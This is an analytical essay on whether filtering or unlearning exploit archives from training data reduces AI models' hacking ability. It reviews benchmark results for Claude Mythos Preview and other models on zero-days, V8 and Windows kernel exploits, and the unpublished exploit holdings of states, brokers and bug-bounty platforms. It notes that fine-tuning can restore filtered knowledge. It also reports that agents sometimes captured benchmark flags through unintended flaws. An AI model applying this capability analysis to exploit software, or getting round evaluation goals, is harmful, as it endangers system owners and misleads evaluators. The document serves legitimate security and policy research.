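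*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on WMDP-Cyber, where random guessing gets 25%, and on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects.

| Study | Model | WMDP-Cyber before | WMDP-Cyber after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
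|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Zephyr, 7 billion parameters | 42.9 | 24.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Yi, 34 billion | 45.8 | 29.2 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* | Zephyr, 7 billion | 43.1 | 26.5 | 58.9 | 58.1 |

These results are less successful than they look because the small drop in the general score hides a larger drop in one subject. Li and colleagues found that their smaller model kept its knowledge of college computer science but lost much of its knowledge of basic computer security, which defenders need as much as attackers do.

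Part of the problem is that some WMDP-Cyber questions are harmless. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a human check of 128 questions that judged 20 harmless, including one that asked which command changes a file's permissions. A perfect unlearning method would therefore leave a model guessing on 108 questions and answering the other 20 as well as before. A model that started at 58 percent would then score about 30 percent. By the same calculation, Zephyr would score about 28 percent, so its actual score of 24.9 percent suggests that the unlearning removed harmless knowledge too.

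Redirection at run time keeps more of the general score, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the redirection. This method can therefore only protect models that a company serves itself.

These scores don't measure whether unlearning made a model worse at exploiting software. Li and colleagues point out that a model can do well on the questions and still be unable to combine the facts into an attack. Conversely, a model that has lost its knowledge of how Metasploit works might still be able to find a bug from a crash report, but the table doesn't test this.

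A proper filtering experiment on hacking would be expensive because it may need a large model. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they couldn't afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities. If a small model can't build a browser exploit even with every archive in its training data, removing the archives won't show whether they matter. Contest challenges might be a practical alternative, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in the last section solved 13 percent of them before any extra training. Someone could train two models of that size, one without exploit archives and write-ups, give both the same practice at using tools, and compare them on the challenges.

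### What developers say they do

Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues looked at several developers' public statements in 2025 and found that no developer explained precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result.

Recent documents give little more detail about filtering hacking content. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a new language model, lists filters for duplicate text, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. Filters for individual harms are still to come. Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes the pretraining data of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as "large, diverse datasets". For Claude Opus 4.7, an unofficial copy of the hub mentions "deduplication and classification" without naming the categories. Anthropic may filter exploit code, but neither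 summary mentions it.

Anthropic has been more open about reducing hacking skill during training. When it released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said the model was less capable at hacking than Mythos Preview and added, in a statement that ITPro quoted, "During its training we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities." That could mean filtering, unlearning, or less practice on security tasks. Anthropic did not claim in that statement that the efforts worked.

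The available scores don't show whether Anthropic succeeded in reducing Opus 4.7's hacking ability. According to the security blogger jcmunera, Opus 4.7 reproduced 73.1 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, against 83.1 percent for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is a generally stronger model, so the reduction can't account for the whole gap. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged Opus 4.7 about as good at hacking as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, although it was better at coding. Better coding normally brings better hacking, so this is the pattern a successful reduction would produce. But Anthropic would have to publish results for a version trained without the reduction before anyone could be confident.

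In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz wrote that the later model was weaker at attacks "in part by avoiding relevant training". The skipped training was probably practice on security tasks, which a company can leave out without changing its pretraining data. If so, Anthropic is withholding training environments rather than published exploits. Opus 4.7 also came with a separate system that blocks suspicious requests but doesn't remove any knowledge from the model.

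### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

O'Brien and colleagues theorize that filtering fails for general tendencies, such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from almost any text, but works for precise knowledge that only a small share of documents contain. Altering a virus requires that kind of knowledge, but much of hacking does not, because triggering a flaw in a program takes the same skills as ordinary debugging, which no developer is going to filter out. Bengio and colleagues note that strong coding ability is valuable for legitimate work and also open to misuse.

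The later stages of exploitation may be more like biology, because getting past a browser's defences depends on specialised techniques that relatively few documents describe in detail. Filtering out those documents might leave a model able to crash a program but much less able to take it over. This is a guess, and the filter would matter less if such skill can also arise from general training, as some developers say.

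Even this narrower filter would be hard to build. Common hacking terms such as "payload", "injection", "overflow" and "shell" also appear in ordinary programming manuals, so a word list would flag a lot of harmless text. Searching for CVE numbers wouldn't help much either, because so many exploits and patches don't have one. Rathi and Radford found that even a small rise in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but Rathi and Radford's models then did worse on everything else, which is a serious drawback for a company that sells a coding assistant.

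Public archives are also easy to look up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and filtered models answered them well when given a paper abstract containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstract, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and an abstract together. The test probably exaggerates the value of looking things up, because the team designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. Understanding a long article about a browser exploit well enough to build another exploit is harder. For simpler flaws, though, models already turn a public advisory and patch into a working exploit, as the last section described.

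The third difference is that a program can tell within seconds whether an exploit ran, while finding out whether an altered virus spreads more easily takes weeks of laboratory work. A filtered model can therefore learn hacking by trial and error, without reading anybody's exploit. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the main obstacle for someone trying to undo a biology filter, and they note that the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. In hacking, the archives are free, and a training environment produces new data for as long as somebody pays for the computing. OpenAI's open-weight model gained almost nothing from practicing on 264 contest challenges, but a determined developer could provide much more practice.

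### The case against data governance, and a reply

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo and colleagues argue that controlling training data cannot contain the risk from AI hacking, partly because general reasoning and coding skill survive filtering. Much of the software at risk, they add, is obscure and never appeared in the training data, so a model that can attack it isn't relying on memory. An agent can also fetch whatever it lacks while it works. Finally, the developer has to catch nearly everything, while an attacker with thousands of targets can fail at most of them and still make money.

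Zhuo and colleagues argue this but did not test a filtered model. They also write that expert AI hackers are hard to train because good attack data is scarce and agents have not yet learned to use many specialist security tools. This weakens their argument, because neither would be much of an obstacle if a model needed only general reasoning. Their argument from general skill is most convincing for simple flaws and least convincing for difficult ones.

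The point about attackers who can tolerate failed attempts is stronger. If a filter made a model succeed one tenth as often for the same money, CVE-Genie's cost per flaw would rise from $2.77 to about $28, which would deter hardly anyone. A working Firefox exploit would cost about $20,000 instead of $2,000, which is too much for many criminals but not for a government.

Filtering could still be worthwhile against some people. Someone who downloads a small open model to run at home usually can't train a better one, and may not know how to set up a practice environment. Small models also seem to depend more on specialised material, since they gained the most from training on public write-ups. The filtering experiments used models of about this size, so their results are most likely to apply to small models. But fine-tuning can restore filtered knowledge for far less than the original training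 cost, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 fine-tuning steps could run several thousand more for very little. People can also download a stronger unfiltered model instead, so filtering a small model helps only if most developers of capable open models filter theirs too.

Removing exploit knowledge would also hurt defenders, who need to know how an attack works to write a detection rule or check a patch. Li and colleagues accept that removing hacking knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers, and suggest giving the public the reduced model and approved security professionals the full one. Rathi and Radford think a developer could make the full version fairly cheaply by training the filtered model on the missing material afterwards. Anthropic is already trying this kind of approval with Opus 4.7. According to jcmunera, the model's new safeguards can block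 legitimate security work, so professionals have to apply to a verification programme. That suits a security company with paperwork and a named client better than a volunteer who maintains free software. The volunteer may prefer to run an open model privately, and would then have only the filtered version.

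## Tests of current models on bugs and techniques not in the archives

Researchers can tell only indirectly how much the archives matter for the strongest models. They give a model something the archives cannot contain, such as an unreported flaw, and see how far it gets. Most published results are for Claude Mythos Preview and date from April to June 2026.

### Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview

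Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to find and exploit flaws, and that the skill was "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". A newsletter article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, turned this into the stronger claim that Anthropic had not trained the model on security-related tasks.

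Anthropic's wording doesn't rule out training that taught exploitation indirectly. Ordinary programming practice includes reproducing crashes and repairing memory errors, so a developer can teach much of the early part of exploitation without intending to. The claim also doesn't cover pretraining. Carlini and colleagues credit language models' success partly to their "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs", and they say that the exploitation techniques Mythos Preview used were already well understood. Together, their statements suggest that general training turned knowledge the model already had into a working skill, which doesn't imply that the archives are unimportant.

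The claim seems to conflict with Mowshowitz's report that Opus 5 was weaker at attacks partly because relevant training was left out. If the report is right, such training normally helps models carry out attacks.

The best evidence for the claim is how suddenly the skill appeared. In Anthropic's earlier work on Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced only two working exploits. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview wrote 181. Both models attacked a test program without the browser's outer layers of defence, so neither figure measures success against Firefox as people use it.

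The two models came out within months of each other and were presumably trained on much the same public record, so new archive material can hardly explain a jump from two exploits to 181. The cause was probably something else Anthropic changed, such as the model's size or the amount of training on programming tasks. The archives may still have been necessary, because a stronger model can get more out of the same material.

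### Flaws nobody had reported

Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days because a model tested on known flaws may remember the answer. This had already happened in a few cases when they asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux flaws and it referred to published walkthroughs.

For the zero-day search, the researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked the model, in effect, to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies then worked on different files, starting with the most promising. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

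One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted ordinary internet connections. Triggering it meant combining two small mistakes, one of which seemed harmless, with a number so large that the system misread its sign. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs over OpenBSD, which also produced several dozen other findings. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have tested heavily with automated tools. It found another flaw, in a program that runs virtual machines, that could corrupt the host computer's memory, but it could not turn the flaw into a working attack.

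These results rule out recall of the particular flaw, but the model could still have relied on general knowledge from the archives. The OpenBSD flaw was new to everyone, but it was an integer overflow, in which a number is too large for the space reserved for it, and public advisories describe many of those. Carlini and colleagues say that the exploits used new flaws and new combinations, but that the building blocks were familiar, as they are for most human attackers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as good as elite researchers but said it had found no entirely new classes of vulnerability.

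Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also doubts that Mythos Preview improved most at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations were 262 percent above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

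### Turning a known flaw into an exploit

Epoch AI is much more confident that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits. Much of the evidence comes from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which both start from known flaws.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley) gave each model three attempts at each of the 41 V8 flaws, with up to 300 turns per attempt. Each turn consisted of some reasoning and one action. Mythos Preview reached full control on 18 flaws. It reached full control on 16 in a second set of runs, in which the testing software prompted models that were stuck or running out of turns. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) combined the two sets and reported 21, so that figure reflects six attempts per flaw, half of them in runs where the software could prompt the model.

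Lee and Brumley write that they alone conducted the experiments, but Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and the benchmark's authors verified the results. Who ran the tests matters less than it would with human judges, because the grading is automatic. However, Epoch AI could not find Mythos Preview's results in the run data Lee and Brumley published, which makes those results harder for outsiders to check.

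The existing public exploits for a flaw from 2023 worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time, using a method that Lee believes nobody had published. Lee had privately discussed the same plan with the author of an earlier exploit for the flaw, and both had dismissed it as too complicated.

This is the best documented case of a model using a technique beyond the published record, and it bears directly on whether keeping knowledge private works. Two experts kept an idea to themselves, and a model with no access to their conversation put it into practice. But it is one case, and the model may have read the public exploits for the same flaw, which would have shown it where the difficulty was. Lee's statement also depends on his knowledge of a large, scattered literature, although few people know it better.

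Elsewhere in ExploitBench, the models seemed to rely on the archives. The instructions stated that each model had no prior knowledge of any vulnerability, but this could not remove what it had learned in training. The grader's repeated runs defeated simple copying, and 429 submissions earned no credit for the fixed memory addresses they relied on. Lee and Brumley nevertheless saw models recalling general techniques from training data, as a human researcher would. They don't claim to have ruled out memorised exploits in every run.

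The weaker models' successes also suggest that they depend on written material. Several public models gained some control inside the engine through flaws in its handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format for browsers, but none did so through flaws in the compiler that speeds up a page's code while it runs. Lee and Brumley explain that the path from a WebAssembly flaw to control is short and well documented, while exploiting compiler flaws requires reasoning about timing and several stages of translation. Either the documentation or the simpler reasoning could account for the difference. Mythos Preview succeeded on both kinds of flaw, so it presumably relied less on whatever helped the weaker models.

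ExploitGym is broader. Wang and colleagues took 520 of its 898 flaws from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. Models received a description of each flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 120 and Opus 4.6 in 15. Wang and colleagues told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70 percent of the flaws allow an attacker to run code, so Mythos Preview succeeded on about a quarter of the feasible tasks.

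The comparison has weaknesses. Anthropic ran the tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Cheng and colleagues say that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions. Only a Claude-based judge checked whether the exploits in these runs used the intended flaw. In a trial that compared it with human reviewers, the judge wrongly accepted two of 28 exploits that had used a different flaw. If the same error rate applied here, Mythos Preview's total would be about five too high, which is small compared with its lead over Opus 4.6.

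Mythos Preview also captured the benchmark's secret flag another 69 times by attacking a flaw other than the intended one, and GPT-5.5 did so 90 times. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the first. In rarer cases it gave up on the given flaw and searched the program for others. Some of these flaws may be independent discoveries, but Wang and colleagues point out that agents may already know about vulnerabilities in old versions of software.

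When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with the standard defences switched on, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Opus 4.6 failed all of them. They cite published sources for several of the methods that got past the defences, including a 2016 mailing-list post and a 2024 blog post by a security company. At least some of the successful methods were therefore in the archives, and getting past defences is the part of the work where specialist reading would help a model most.

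### Flaws published after the cutoff

A model is less likely to be recalling an answer when it is tested on a flaw that became public after its knowledge cutoff. In one ExploitGym task, GPT-5.4 started from a five-line input that Google's automated testing had reported in October 2025, after the model's cutoff. On a normal build of V8, the input produced only a harmless error message. GPT-5.4 worked out the cause and built an exploit that ran its own code, but the exploit failed once Wang and colleagues restored the usual defences.

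SCONE-bench tests attacks on smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts, all with real-world exploits that became public after 1 January 2026, the latest cutoff of any model they tested. Each model had eight attempts per contract to find the flaw itself and steal the funds in a simulation. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12. It took $35 million in simulated money, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

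The dollar figure depends heavily on a few contracts that held a lot of money, so the count is more informative. With only 12 cases, even a perfect score is consistent with a true success rate just under 80 percent. Attackers had already stolen from every contract on the list, so each was certain to contain a flaw. The original version of the benchmark contained 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025, and many of those attacks are public. Nobody has sorted the 12 new flaws by how closely they resemble the older ones.

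A harder test used Microsoft Windows, whose source code is not public. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested models on 21 Windows kernel flaws from January and February 2026, after every model's training cutoff. They gave the models what an attacker would have on the day of the patch, including the compiled programs before and after the fix and Microsoft's short advisory. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the flaws. With eight, it went from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 crashed Windows with 15 and never gained complete control.

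The same team gave models 18 Firefox patches after removing the accompanying tests, which can reveal how to trigger a flaw. Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits from the patches, and Opus 4.8 produced two.

| Test | Flaws | What the model received | All flaws newer than every cutoff? | Full exploits, Mythos Preview | Full exploits, best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 | Description and patch | No such rule | 18, or 21 with the prompted runs | None in the same software |
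| ExploitGym, defences off | 898 | Description and triggering input | No such rule | 157 | 120 |
| Firefox patches | 18 | Patch without its test | No such rule | 8 | 2 |
| Windows kernel | 21 | Advisory and compiled programs before and after the patch | Yes | 8 | None |
| SCONE-bench | 12 | The contract | Yes | 12 | Fewer than 12 |

The Windows study is probably the strongest evidence, because it tests new flaws in a difficult target and covers the last stages of exploitation. It shows that Mythos Preview can exploit a flaw that no training document describes. But people have been publishing ways to attack the Windows kernel for decades, and the patch narrowed the search to the code Microsoft had changed. The study can't show how the model would have done without those techniques or the patch.

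### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic took part in all these tests of Mythos Preview, so outside results are useful even when they measure something slightly different. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds much of its own test material, reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level contest challenges. No model had solved a challenge at that level before April 2025.

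AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, and estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Because AISI designed the network itself, a model is less likely to have read a solution than with a public contest, though the individual steps may well use standard methods. The network had no human defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own, and declined to say how it would do against well-defended ones.

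Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had scored close to GPT-5.5, which explains some of the disagreement about whether Anthropic had exaggerated. The index includes outside tests as well as Anthropic's own, so the evidence for the jump doesn't come only from the company. But the index doesn't show whether the jump came from practice on thousands of security tasks or from a general improvement in programming.

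Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, improved less. It completed 36.7 percent of runs on a set of full attack scenarios from the security company Irregular, compared with 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 percent for Opus 4.8.

Open-weight models are further behind. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.7 gained some control inside the engine on 12 flaws, and the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.1 did so on three. Two other Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7, managed none without prompting. GLM 5.1 solved four ExploitGym tasks. AISI has estimated that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. They could take longer to match Mythos Preview, because it was well ahead of the trend. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at its level to be widely available within six to 12 months.

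This lag matters for efforts to limit open models by filtering their training data. If models learn to turn archive knowledge into exploits mainly through general progress in coding, open models will gain much of that skill as their coding catches up, and a filter would have to remove enough of the underlying knowledge to offset that progress.

### How to separate skill from archive knowledge

No published experiment compares a frontier model trained on the exploit archives with an otherwise identical one trained without them. Every model in this section was trained on the public record, including those tested on new flaws.

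Training two models strong enough for a direct experiment would be extremely expensive, but the two could share most of their training. A developer would pretrain one model on data that excludes exploit databases, contest write-ups and exploitation research. It would then continue training two copies for the same number of tokens, one on the excluded material and the other on ordinary technical text, such as programming manuals and discussions of bugs.

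Testing Anthropic's claim about explicit training requires a second comparison. The developer would train two versions of each copy, one with only ordinary programming practice and the other with the same amount of practice including security tasks, for four models in total. If Anthropic is right, the two models without security practice should do nearly as well as the two with it. If exploit archives matter mainly at the later stages, the models trained without the archives should still trigger crashes but fall behind when they have to get past a browser's defences.

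The developer would test all four on flaws reported after training ended, first with no help, then with the patch, and then with a searchable copy of the archives, since a real attacker can look things up. ExploitBench's separate stages would show where each model stops. The developer should also record the cost of each success, because filtering might double the price of an exploit without preventing it.

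Even this design has problems. Exploitation methods also appear in ordinary engineering documents and in the tests that come with patches, so the model would still learn some of what was removed. A model may also learn less from material that arrives late in training than from the same material mixed in from the start, which would make the archives look less valuable than they are. Only a few companies could afford the experiment, and some of them sell the models in question.

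Removing a single method from the training data would take less work and be easier to check. Google turned on V8's heap sandbox, an important defence, by default in 2024, and researchers have since published methods of bypassing it. A developer could remove every description of one of these methods from its training data, then test whether the trained model can still produce the method.

Researchers could test whether a model finds unpublished techniques without training a new model. Lee's unpublished exploit plan was an accidental version of this test, but he could only notice the overlap after the model had succeeded. Nobody recorded how many other privately known methods Mythos Preview failed to find. In a fair version, researchers would ask exploit developers to write down their unpublished methods for a set of flaws and would seal the list. They would then run the model on the same flaws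 and count the matches.

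## What remains unpublished and who holds it

Lee's unpublished plan for a V8 exploit is a small example of residual data, meaning unpublished exploit knowledge that its holders could still keep from models. Governments, companies and professional hackers hold most of it. Keeping it private limits models only if it is scarce and would teach them something the public archives don't. A lot of secret material fails one of these tests. For example, a company may keep a report of a common website flaw private because it describes the company's systems, but a model can learn the same lesson from thousands of public examples.

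The table gives a judgement on each kind of holding. Outsiders can inspect very few of these collections, so the judgements are based on official documents, press reports and the effect of similar public material on models.

| Holding | Would a model gain something the archives lack? | Is it scarce? |
|---|---|---|
| State stockpiles | Yes, for the later stages of exploitation | Yes |
| Flaws that companies must report to governments | Very little | Only until the patch |
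| Exploits held by brokers and spyware makers | Yes, especially full attacks on phones | Yes |
| Private bug-bounty reports | Some, about flaws in how a business works | No |
| Vendors' bug trackers | Some, about which bugs attackers can exploit | Partly |
| Penetration-test reports | Little | No |
| Penetration testers' logs | Probably a lot | Yes |
| Closed source code and firmware | Some | Source code yes, compiled programs mostly no |
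| Knowledge of industrial systems | Yes, for those systems | Yes |
| AI developers' unpatched findings | Very little | Less each month |
| AI developers' trajectories and training environments | Yes | Yes, outside a few companies |

### State stockpiles

Intelligence agencies, armed forces and police keep zero-days to break into computers. The United States has published more than most governments about how it decides which ones to keep. Its Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which dates from 2010, makes agencies weigh a flaw's usefulness against the danger of leaving it unpatched.

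Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how U.S. agencies decide whether to disclose a zero-day. An agency that finds one sends a description to a secretariat run by the National Security Agency (NSA) and recommends disclosing or keeping it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five days to say how either choice would affect their work. If the agencies can't agree, a review board votes. The agency has seven business days to act on a decision to disclose. If the board chooses secrecy, it reconsiders the flaw every year, or sooner if criminals or foreign states start using it.

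Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity adviser to President Obama, told Zero Day that until 2013 the NSA was the only agency reviewing the software flaws it held, and that its reviews didn't follow the rules.

The government has published one count, in a one-page report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Agencies disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 fiscal year, of which 29 were new to the process and ten were ones the board had kept in earlier years. The page doesn't include the number of flaws the board kept. ODNI also doesn't know how many of the 39 were patched, because the agencies don't collect that information.

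The size of the stockpile can be roughly estimated. Officials have said that the government discloses more than 90 percent of the flaws it reviews. If that held in 2023, when it disclosed 29 new flaws, it withheld about three new ones. A 2017 RAND study of one private collection found that flaws typically lasted about seven years. At three a year, that would put the reviewed stockpile at around 20. Jason Healey of Columbia University estimated in 2016 that it numbered in the dozens. But releasing ten old flaws in 2023 would have removed half of a stockpile of 20, so either that year was unusual or the board keeps more than officials suggest.

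The estimate also excludes flaws that bypass the board. Flaws are exempt if an agency buys them under a non-disclosure agreement or a foreign government shares them under a memorandum of understanding. Sellers want non-disclosure agreements when they plan to sell the same flaw to several customers, so the exemption could cover much of the commercial market. Britain's GCHQ runs a similar process, but most governments publish nothing about theirs.

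Google's count of exploited zero-days gives a lower limit for what all governments and criminals hold, because someone held each one in secret before it was used. Google saw an average of eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports 22 in August 2026. Nobody knows how many others went unnoticed.

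American policy may also change. Healey told Zero Day that he could imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default. A president can rewrite the process for deciding which vulnerabilities to disclose because it is mostly policy, although a law requires annual reports to Congress. In September 2026, Healey and Daniel argued in *After the Flood* that the coming surge in vulnerabilities found by AI requires changes to how the government retains them.

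A model could learn a good deal from the exploits, but little from knowing that these flaws exist. A spy agency needs an attack that works the first time, on several versions of the target, without a crash that might alert the owner. The archives contain little about how to build such an attack. Still, 20 exploits might be too few to teach a general skill, since the fine-tuning studies described earlier mostly used hundreds or thousands of examples.

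### Laws that collect unpatched flaws

Some governments also receive reports of flaws that other people found. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The rules also forbid sharing unpublished details with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

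Alibaba Cloud, whose employee Chen Zhaojun found the Log4Shell flaw, told Apache about it but did not promptly tell China's industry ministry, which suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the company for six months. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the duty to report flaws to the ministry might help the Chinese state to stockpile them. In 2023 researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced routes by which the reports could reach organisations that work with China's main civilian intelligence service. Neither Microsoft nor the Atlantic Council showed that a particular report had been used in an attack.

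The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has imposed a narrower reporting duty since September 2026, covering only flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Manufacturers must send an initial warning within 24 hours, describe the general nature of the flaw and the exploit within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days of a fix. These reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

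More than 50 security experts objected to an earlier draft of the EU law in 2023 because they feared it would give dozens of government agencies access to a live list of unpatched flaws. The final law lets a national team delay passing on a report when the risk is too high. If Google's count of 141 exploited vulnerabilities in eight months is close to complete, the EU system should receive at most a few hundred a year, far fewer than China's broader rule could produce.

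The United States is trying a coordination programme called Gold Eagle for flaws that AI finds. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts consider the government's promises overblown but think the programme could help organisations decide what to patch.

These collections would be useful to a spy agency looking for targets. They are poor training data, because a model would learn almost nothing from descriptions of flaws that it couldn't learn from a hundred thousand existing CVE records. The danger is that a capable model given the list at run time could start working on an exploit before a patch exists.

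### Brokers and spyware makers

Exploit brokers buy exploits from researchers and sell them to governments, and some used to advertise their prices. In 2019 Zerodium, an American broker, offered up to $2.5 million for an attack that could take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. In 2024 Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone attacks. These were opening offers from companies that wanted publicity, so researchers may have been paid less.

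Attacks like these are full chains, which combine several exploits. One gets the attacker's code running inside an app, perhaps through a malicious message. Another escapes the restrictions the phone places on that app, and a third gives control of the phone's core software. If any step fails, the whole chain can become useless, and a phone update can suddenly break one of the exploits.

Commercial spyware makers maintain exploit chains as products. In 2024 Google's threat analysts said they were tracking about 40 such companies, and attributed to them 35 of the 72 zero-days known to have been used against Google's products since mid-2014. The count includes only detected exploits, so the total is higher.

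The best evidence about the quality of unpublished exploits comes from an exploit chain made by NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company. Google's Project Zero analysed it in 2021 and found that the attackers had built a small working computer out of more than 70,000 logical operations in an image format. A model trained on the public archives at the time would have had no example of anything quite like it, but current models have one because Project Zero published its analysis.

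High exploit prices are a sign of scarcity, although they also pay for exclusivity and legal risk. AI may already be making some exploits less scarce. The Italian startup Bynario reported eight exploits to Apple last year. This year its seven-person team used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks, according to Sims's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*. One of them gave an attacker full control of a Mac without corrupting memory, so Apple's newest memory defences did not stop it.

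The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* attributes the price in its title to Bynario's chief executive, who put the flaw's black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000. He had an obvious interest in a high number, and neither article mentions a buyer. To limit junk reports, Apple had capped the number of reports one researcher could have open. The cap initially blocked Bynario from submitting five of its finds, so real exploits stayed in private hands for longer. Bynario's results suggest that single Mac exploits are getting cheaper to produce, but they are much weaker evidence about the cost of a full exploit chain against a phone.

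### Private bug-bounty reports

Bug-bounty programmes pay outside researchers to report flaws. A few companies, of which HackerOne is one of the largest, run these programmes for thousands of other organisations. Most reports to HackerOne stay private unless the researcher and the customer agree to publish them.

In April 2026 HackerOne announced that submissions had risen 76 percent in a year to a record in March, with about a quarter confirmed as exploitable. The announcement omits the total, but *What Happened to HackerOne?*, an unsigned blog post on The CyberSec Guru, gives it as 46,947. Together, these figures imply about 11,700 real vulnerabilities in one month. By comparison, VulnCheck's staff handled about 20,000 public exploits and analyses in all of 2025.

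Growth has continued since. Tony Lee of HackerOne (2026) reports in *Navigating the AI Wave* that the third quarter was 130 percent above the same quarter of 2025, and that AI agents now process close to half of all reports. Smaller platforms that specialise in cryptocurrency show the same pattern. Ng (2026) gives an average of 6,100 reports a month for HackenProof and a rise of 136 percent for Immunefi in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*.

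A typical report contains more than most CVE records. It gives the steps to reproduce the flaw, its consequences and often a proof of concept, followed by a discussion with the people who check it. But many reports concern familiar website flaws, which the archives cover well. AI tools also now produce a large share of new submissions, so a model trained on those would learn partly from the output of other models.

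Business logic flaws are mistakes in how an organisation's processes work, such as a refund procedure that a customer can abuse or an approval step that a user can skip. They can exist even when the code does exactly what the programmer intended. Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, says in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026) that AI is less reliable at finding these flaws. In the company's survey, 72 percent of researchers called them their fastest-growing category.

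HackerOne sells access to human researchers, so it benefits if customers believe this. Google's behaviour provides some independent support. IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?* reports that in April 2026 Google changed the bounty programmes for Chrome, Android and its devices to favour "categories that remain more challenging for automated AI tooling to find". Private reports could plausibly help a model find such flaws, though what works against one company's refund system may not work against another's.

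### The HackerOne dispute

The question of who may train on these reports became public in early 2026. On 26 January, HackerOne (2026) launched a penetration-testing service in which AI agents do much of the work and human experts check the results. The company said its agents were "trained and refined using proprietary exploit intelligence" drawn from years of testing real companies' systems.

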